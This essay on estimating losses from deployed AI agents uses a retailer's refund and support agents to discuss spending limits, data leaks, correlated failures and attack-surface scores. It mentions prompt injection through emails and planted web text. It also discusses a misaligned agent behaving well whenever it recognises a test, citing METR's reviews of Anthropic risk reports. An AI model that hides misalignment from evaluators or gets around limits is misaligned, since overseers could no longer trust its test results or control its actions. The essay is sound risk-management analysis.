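Even with a nightly limit, a thief who took $1,000 every night would have $365,000 after a year, three times the original maximum. The retailer would also need someone to compare refunds with returned goods, perhaps once a week.

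Requiring approval also costs money. Suppose customers are entitled to $3,000 of refunds on an ordinary night, at $35 each. With a $1,000 limit, about 57 of them would have to wait until morning. If each delay cost the retailer $1 in extra messages and lost goodwill, the limit would cost about $20,800 a year to avoid an expected loss of less than $6,000.

A limit of $5,000 would interrupt only unusually busy nights. The retailer can compare the two without knowing the probability precisely, because a limit pays for itself when

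p > yearly cost of the limit ÷ reduction in the largest loss

If the $5,000 limit costs $500 a year, it is worthwhile when the chance of a disastrous night is above about 0.4%. The $1,000 limit is worthwhile only above about 17%. A retailer that takes the reduction in loss from the inventory and has only a rough guess of the chance, such as "a few per cent", can choose the $5,000 limit with some confidence.

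### Why disclosed data is different

Refunds go out one at a time, each for a known amount, so the payment service can keep a running total and stop them when it gets too high. Customer records have no comparable amount to add up, and the agent could send all 80,000 in one message. Stopping the agent afterwards would not recover copies that other people already have.

The retailer could limit the number of records instead. If the database released no more than 50 an hour, at most 600 could leave overnight. That would protect more than 99% of the customers, but it wouldn't limit the harm to a customer whose record leaked. Most leaked addresses might lead only to junk mail, while one might reach a violent former partner. Averaging the harm across all the records would hide that case.

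A limit on disclosure therefore has to take effect before the data leaves, and preferably before the agent reads it, for example by restricting the agent's database access to the open ticket.

### Many copies of one agent

Whether failures are connected doesn't affect the total expected loss, but it can greatly change the loss in the worst year. Suppose a supplier provides the same support agent to 100 retailers, each with a 5% chance of losing $120,000 in a year. The table compares independent failures with failures that share a single cause, such as a faulty update.

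| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total loss | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Chance that nobody loses anything | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that the total exceeds $1.2 million | About 1% | 5% |
| Total if the shared cause occurs | Not applicable | $12 million |

An insurer that assumed losses were independent might set aside $1.2 million and expect that to be enough in 99 years out of 100. If the losses shared a cause, the insurer would be $10.8 million short about once every 20 years.

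Real agents fall somewhere between the two columns. Copies with the same model, instructions and tools share most of their weaknesses, and an attacker can send the same email to all of them. Using different models helps only partly, because an attack that works on one model often works on others, as Gray Swan's contest showed.

The problem can arise inside one company too. If the retailer ran 20 copies of its agent, each with its own $1,000 limit, it could lose $20,000 in a night, so a single limit should cover all the copies together. All 20 copies might also request approval at once, and one manager could not examine that many requests properly.

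OpenAI recommends that incident responders judge an incident's severity partly by whether other deployments may be exposed. An inventory that records each agent's model, harness and supplier can help them check this quickly. It can therefore show which losses might occur together, but not how often.

### Weighing damage against effort

Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing, computer scientists then at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to get some information about likelihood out of a description of the system itself. Their metric covers a program's methods (pieces of code that others can call), its channels (such as network connections) and its data items (such as files). The attack surface consists of those that an attacker can use to cause damage. Each contributes

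damage potential ÷ attacker's effort

and analysts add up the contributions separately for methods, channels and data items. They judge damage potential from features such as the privileges a method runs with, and effort from the access an attacker needs before using it. The reasoning is that attackers prefer routes that offer a lot of damage for little work, so a higher ratio suggests a likelier route.

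A simplified version for the support agent might give three ways of influencing it invented scores from 1 to 5. One control could limit database access to the open ticket, reducing the damage score from 5 to 3. Another could accept email only from verified customers, raising the effort score for email from 1 to 2.

| Way in | Damage | Effort | Ratio now | With a restricted database | With verified senders |
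|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email to the mailbox | 5 | 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Plant text on a web page | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Edit the agent's instructions with a manager's login | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 8.5 | 5.1 | 6.0 |

Restricting the database looks like the better choice because the analysts gave the remaining damage a 3. A 4 would raise that total from 5.1 to 6.8, and verifying senders would come out ahead. The totals also aren't probabilities, so a fall from 8.5 to 5.1 doesn't mean 40% fewer attacks.

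Manadhata and Wing checked their choices by surveying system administrators and analysing Microsoft's security bulletins. That is more validation than many security scores receive, and it supports using privileges and access rights to compare versions of ordinary software. It gives weaker support for using the metric on agents, because an attacker's main difficulty there may be finding words that the model will obey. Two agents with identical tools would have the same attack surface even if one model resisted prompt injection far better than the other. Analysts could add the model's resistance to the effort score, but they would have to measure it with tests because the inventory doesn't include it. The metric also leaves out accidents, since they involve no attacker whose effort could be scored.

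### Scores designed for agents

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, propose seven measures, including an "Unsafe Action Rate", a "Privilege Escalation Distance" and a "Time-to-Contain". Analysts would calculate them from traces, the records of what an agent did. Unlike a score based on permissions, these measures could give very different results for two agents with the same access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun set out procedures for the measures but describe their test harness as conceptual, so the proposal isn't yet evidence that a better score means fewer losses.

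They also argue that operators must assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. An analyst who takes this literally sets the chance of harm after an attack close to 100%, which leaves mostly the agent's reach and the frequency of attacks to estimate. That is sensible when designing controls, but it would greatly exaggerate the expected loss from a model that resists 99 attacks in 100.

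OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System starts with the severity score of a software flaw and adjusts it for features such as an agent's autonomy, use of tools and memory. The result still describes severity. For ordinary software flaws, a separate system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days. This is possible because researchers have data on which of many thousands of flaws attackers have exploited.

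To validate a score for agents in the same way, researchers would have to score many agents, follow them for a year or more and check whether those with high scores lost more. Past incidents are a poor substitute because Kumar and colleagues' registry lacks the access details needed to calculate a reach-based score.

Anthropic wrote in its March submission to NIST that agent security was improving but there was no agreed way to measure by how much. It added that organisations in regulated sectors need standard methods for testing threats against their own uses to make informed decisions about accepting risk. A retailer that buys a product with a single risk score should ask what the score has predicted.

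### Where the likelihood has to come from

The retailer can estimate some of the missing terms itself. If the refund process has gone wrong about once every two years, according to its logs, the chance that an event starts is very roughly 50% a year. The retailer could then set off the same fault 100 times on a test copy and count how often the controls failed to stop it. Ten failures would give 10%, and multiplying the two would give the 5% in the first table. The retailer can also draw on the other starting points, using a threat catalogue to help choose which faults to try and an attacker profile to help judge who would keep trying.

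This works less well for a misaligned agent, which could behave well whenever it recognised a test. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, raised the concern in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 that awareness of being tested could weaken the results of alignment tests. 100 good test runs might therefore be little evidence of how the agent would behave in its next real run.

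In its August risk report, Anthropic considers reversible and irreversible threats separately. It states its conclusions in words, for example that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe from a hidden, pervasive misalignment. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as a sudden change in abilities as models grow. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the overall rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low".

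METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, described the review as questioning the method but affirming the conclusion.

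The review was relatively lightweight, and Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. The rating concerns catastrophic harm, so the retailer couldn't use it as the probability of a night of bad refunds.

METR's reason for agreeing still matters to anyone who ranks agents by reach. Two agents can have the same permissions but pose very different risks because one model is far more capable of misusing them, and an inventory of permissions wouldn't show that difference. But because the low estimate depends on the model's limited capability, it may last only until the next model, while a limit enforced by the payment service would still hold after the upgrade unless the new model could find a way around it.

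### The cost of ranking by reach alone

A company that ranks agents only by what they could destroy will tend to restrict the most useful ones. Suppose the deployment agent saves the retailer's engineers ten hours a week, worth $100 an hour, or $52,000 a year. Even if the chance of a $2 million loss were 1%, the top of the range, the expected loss would be $20,000. Banning the agent would therefore cost the retailer more than it saved, as long as the retailer could survive the $2 million loss.

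Requiring a person to approve every action has a similar effect. Anthropic argues that much of the efficiency then disappears and the person might as well do the task. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in customers giving them more independence, but the refund example shows that this loss of efficiency can be real.

Supporters of ranking by reach can answer that a probability is easy to manipulate. A manager who wants the deployment agent approved can write 0.01% instead of 1% and make it look 100 times safer, and nobody could disprove the figure for years. A list showing that the agent can replace the whole website is harder to dispute. Anthropic says that protection should increase with what an agent can reach, so a coding assistant confined to a sandbox needs less than an agent that can change live systems.

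Both sides can choose limited access instead of a ban or full access. Anthropic first released Claude in Chrome, an agent that operates a web browser, to about a thousand subscribers, and used what it learned to build safeguards before offering the agent to all paying users. OpenAI advises organisations to begin with a narrow purpose and expand an agent's abilities as they gather evidence that the limits work. The retailer could let its deployment agent release changes to 5% of visitors on its own and require it to ask an engineer before going further. The retailer would keep most of the saving and could start before anyone had agreed on the probability.
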